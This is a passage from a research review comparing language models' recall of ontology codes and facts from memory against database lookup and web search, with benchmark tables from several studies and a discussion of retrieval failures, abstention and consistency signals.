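Lookup helps even more with arbitrary codes. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested models on 1,820 signs and symptoms from descriptions of inherited neurological diseases. Models had to match each one to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and give its code. In the lookup version, the prompt listed the 20 HPO terms closest in meaning to the sign or symptom, found by comparing embeddings from BioBERT, a small biomedical language model.

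| Method | Right term and code |
|---|---|
| BioBERT's closest match | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 from memory | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 with 20 candidates | 88% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 62% |
| GPT-4o with 20 candidates | 85% |

Without candidates, the models usually named the right term, or nearly the right one, but gave the wrong code. When given candidate terms with their codes, they could copy the code and use their language ability to choose among the terms. For "pale fundi", a sign seen at the back of the eye, BioBERT's closest match was "pale eyelashes", but GPT-3.5 picked "depigmented fundus".

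GPT-4o scored 62% from memory, far above its 8.8% on the whole HPO in the earlier study of ontology codes. The terms here are signs that doctors describe in patients, and their codes probably appear in print much more often than the average HPO code. GPT-3.5's small lead over GPT-4o when both were given candidates may also be an artefact, because GPT-3.5 had extracted the terms from the disease descriptions and the experts who marked the answers could see GPT-3.5's assessment of each match.

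In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 48 medicine names, with and without access to the live vocabulary of OMOP, a common format for health records. With access, the model always returned a real identifier with its matching name. Without access, five of its identifiers did not exist and the other 43 belonged to something else.

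Lookup stopped the system from inventing identifiers, but the system still sometimes chose the wrong one. In a second test with 150 terms, independent experts compared the system's choices with mappings that human specialists had made earlier. On the 142 terms that both had mapped, the experts rated 8.5% of the system's choices completely wrong, compared with 24.6% of the specialists'.

### Newer models with and without web search

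*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four commercial models with and without their built-in web search. The current version of the tests, from August 2026, has 783 questions about facts from before May 2024 and 288 about facts that changed after the models' cutoffs. For the second set, Kale also tried a simple program that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

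| Model | Older facts, memory | Older facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, Google program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Search narrowed the gap between the models. From memory, GPT-5 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 34 points on the older facts. With search it led by 16, and on the changed facts with the Google program it led by only 6. Someone with good search therefore gains less from paying for a model with a better memory.

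Search also made a smaller share of the correct answers wrong than it had on PopQA. Haiku searched on 681 of the older questions, which corrected 295 of its answers and made 33 wrong, or 14% of those it had right from memory. GPT-3 had lost 29% on PopQA, but the comparison is rough because the questions differ. Kale's corresponding counts for the two larger models are hard to use because they conflict with the overall scores. They list 418 wrong answers from GPT-5 without search, but its score of 75.5% allows for only about 192.

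None of these questions came from a thesaurus or a biographical dictionary, and the facts they cover are probably better documented than most entries in either. Models would recall obscure entries less well, but a web search would also find less about them.

### How lookup fails

Kale had two people classify a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. On the older facts, 50% to 60% of these errors came from a poor search query, such as one that left out an important condition. Another 23% to 40% came from outdated or inadequate sources. The model had found the right information and failed to use it in only 11% to 17% of cases.

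Whether lookup helps can depend on the search tool. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool. It scored 36.1% with DuckDuckGo and 41.0% with Tavily, both lower than without search. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored higher with each of the three tools than without search. This resembles the PopQA result, where weak search did the most harm on questions the model could already answer from memory.

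Models also stop reading too early. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. On August 8, 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

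Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases where it used its normal search tool. In a controlled comparison of seven model set-ups with the same search results, answers based only on the short previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened and cited a page. However, of 33 outdated answers to questions that asked for a source, 27 cited a page that contradicted them.

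Some errors persist even when the evidence is in the prompt. On 50 claims about which club an athlete plays for, Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated club 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted the outdated club in 8 of 49 cases with the page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's internal activations and found that the new club often ranked above the old one in the upper layers, but fell below it near the end.

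Lookup can also produce a wrong answer when the right entry is missing. The HPO prompt instructed the models to pick the best candidate and did not offer "none of these", so following it meant picking a wrong term if the right one was absent. Ahn and colleagues' system returned an identifier for eight terms that the human specialists had been unable to map. The researchers count these as successes but leave them out of the relevance comparison, so the eight could be good matches or poor matches for terms with no suitable entry.

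Nearly all of these failures involve searching text or interpreting loose wording. They are unlikely in a query of a current copy of the Gene Ontology for the exact label "kidney development".

### Looking up only when necessary

If memory is better for some questions and lookup for others, a system could choose between them, an approach called adaptive retrieval. With a perfect choice for each question, GPT-3 would have scored 51% on PopQA, compared with 41% when it always used the passage. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested a simple rule of looking up any subject whose page views fell below a threshold, which differed by question type, and answering the rest from memory. The best version, which also used background passages that GPT-3 wrote for itself, scored 46.5%, about 5 points more than any method that treated every question alike. The rule also roughly halved the cost of using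 GPT-3.

These savings depended on having many popular subjects. The same approach cut costs by only 15% on EntityQuestions, which has far fewer of them. In a typical reference work, nearly every entry would fall below the threshold, so a rule based on popularity would require looking up almost everything.

### The "unsure" option

Another approach is to let the model say when it doesn't know, and look up the answer only then. This could fail if the model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance, or says "unsure" when it could have answered. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the second failure in nine open models.

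The questions came from Head-to-Tail, and the models were told to say "unsure" if they didn't know. A second run of the same test blocked "unsure", blank answers and a few other uninformative words, so each model had to continue from its next most probable word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the DBpedia questions.

| Model | Popular, "unsure" allowed | Popular, blocked | Obscure, "unsure" allowed | Obscure, blocked |
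|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.0% | 18.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 16.7% | 7.5% | 7.9% |

When the prompt allowed "unsure" as an answer, Llama 3 70B gave only about half of the answers it could, and appeared to recall less than the older Llama 2 70B. Without that option, it recalled more than Llama 2 70B. A prompt that invites abstention can therefore understate how much a cautious model can recall.

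Blocking "unsure" must also have produced many wrong answers, which the study does not count. More than half of Llama 3 8B's responses to the DBpedia questions were uninformative. Blocking raised its score by 3.8 points on popular subjects and 2.5 on obscure ones, so at most about 8% and 5% of those responses became right answers. Most of the rest presumably became wrong answers. Tao and colleagues present the method only as a way to measure hidden knowledge.

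They also report that the right answer was often among a model's most probable next words even when the model didn't choose it. For Llama 3 8B, the right answer was the first choice for 17.2% of DBpedia questions and among the top five for 57.9%. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because any word fragment that shared three consecutive letters with the answer counted as a match, so "the" would match "Netherlands".

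Excessive caution does fairly little harm in a system that can look things up. If the model outputs "unsure" for a fact it could have recalled, the system makes one unnecessary query. A confident wrong answer is worse because the system then makes no query.

### Consistency as a sign of knowledge

A model's answers may also reveal uncertainty by changing from one attempt to the next. Bombieri and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia, using 1,000 codes from the Gene Ontology and 1,000 from ICD-10. They asked for each code in three ways:

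- ten times in identical form, with the randomness in the model's word choice set to zero
- eleven times with increasing randomness, a setting called temperature
- once in each of five languages, with the label left in English

They measured consistency as

1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1),

where M is the number of attempts and U is the number of different answers. If eleven attempts produce three different codes, for example, consistency is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

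Repeating the same prompt was no use, because with no randomness a model tends to repeat its answer whether or not it is right. Varying the temperature or the language worked much better. The researchers again sorted the codes into 50 groups by how common they were on the web. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between a group's average consistency and its average accuracy was 0.95 across temperatures and 0.85 across languages. For the other models and ICD-10, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. On the Gene Ontology, Pythia's consistency tracked its accuracy less well across languages than across temperatures, perhaps because its training text was mainly English.

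Group averages make the link look stronger than it would for single entries, as with the earlier correlations between recall and web counts. The formula also ignores how the votes are divided between codes. A split of ten to one gives a consistency of 0.9, and so does a split of six to five, though the first is a much clearer result.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, for instance if it has learned a common error or always gives the code of a better-known concept. Varied attempts also don't bring out everything a model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, even though a probe ranked them first. Disagreement between attempts is therefore a good reason to look a fact up, but when the exact answer matters, it is worth checking even if the attempts agree.

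### Do models search when they should?

Assistants with a search tool already choose whether to search or answer from memory. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about very well-known facts and 200 about news from after their cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, and was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it replied that it lacked the information, so it seems to have often recognised the gap in its knowledge without searching to fill it.

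The results for the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are unreliable because of faults in the test software. The prompts also differed, since most models were told to search only for current or obscure facts but GPT-5 mini was not.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast decided whether to search partly based on the wording of the question. They searched at least 98% of the time when a news question contained a clue such as "recent" or "2025", but 82% and 77% of the time, respectively, when it didn't. A question about the birthday of a nineteenth-century painter contains no such clue, so models may search for old, obscure facts less often than for news. The study didn't include these facts, which matter most for reference works.

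In Kale's tests, models searched on 77% to 87% of the older questions, including many they could have answered from memory. When they chose not to search, they were right 79% to 94% of the time, so that choice is some evidence that a model knows the answer. But even with 94% accuracy on every field, about 46% of ten-field entries would contain an error if errors were independent. Accuracy was lower after one search and lower still after two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searching does harm, but a simpler explanation is that models search more on harder questions.

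Access to search also made the models overconfident. On average, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points without search and by 17 to 27 points with it. A system that uses confidence to decide whether to search should therefore ask the model for its confidence while search is switched off.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Drafting is the easiest use to defend, especially for subjects that no database covers. At 94.5% accuracy, ten-field entries would contain about one error for every two entries, so an editor would have little to correct. The model would save the editor writing and perhaps some searching, but the editor would still have to check every field.

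Models also do well at suggesting candidates or choosing among them. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol alone assigned ICD-10 parent codes, which are broader than the most specific codes, with 81.0% accuracy. A trained classifier scored 74.3%. A system that combined a classifier with a language model scored 83.2% while calling the language model for only 32% of cases. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol alone is small, so its main benefit is that it needs far fewer calls.

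A database can check a model's codes more or less strictly. *Synthetic Hospital* compares each ICD-10 code a model suggests with the official table and accepts it if the code exists and hospitals can bill for it, so a valid code for the wrong disease still passes. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) uses a stricter check that rejects any code the model hasn't first found through the official indexes or other search tools, so the model can't rely on memory alone.

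A model could also help find errors in a database. Suppose a database has 10,000 fields, 100 of them wrong, and a model is right about 94.5% of the fields. If the model's errors are independent of the database's, and the two never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on about 645 fields. An editor who checked only those fields would find all 100 errors, and about one in six of the fields checked would be wrong in the database. A model that is 75% accurate would disagree with the database on about 2,575 fields, and only about one in 26 of those would be a database error. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a model may have learned the database's mistakes from copies of it.

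The evidence is weakest for using a model's memory as the record itself. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) includes a test in which a model could ask for the official descriptions of the correct diagnoses and then had to write their ICD-10 codes. Even with unlimited questions, it scored only 44 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, which the paper attributes to the step from description to code. A system that looked up the codes in an index of descriptions did better.

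One of the model's errors was writing M54.50 for low back pain where the answer key had M54.5. The American version of ICD-10 replaced M54.5 with more specific codes, including M54.50, in October 2021, so either code could be right depending on the date of the patient's record. A dated copy of the code list would show which one applied.
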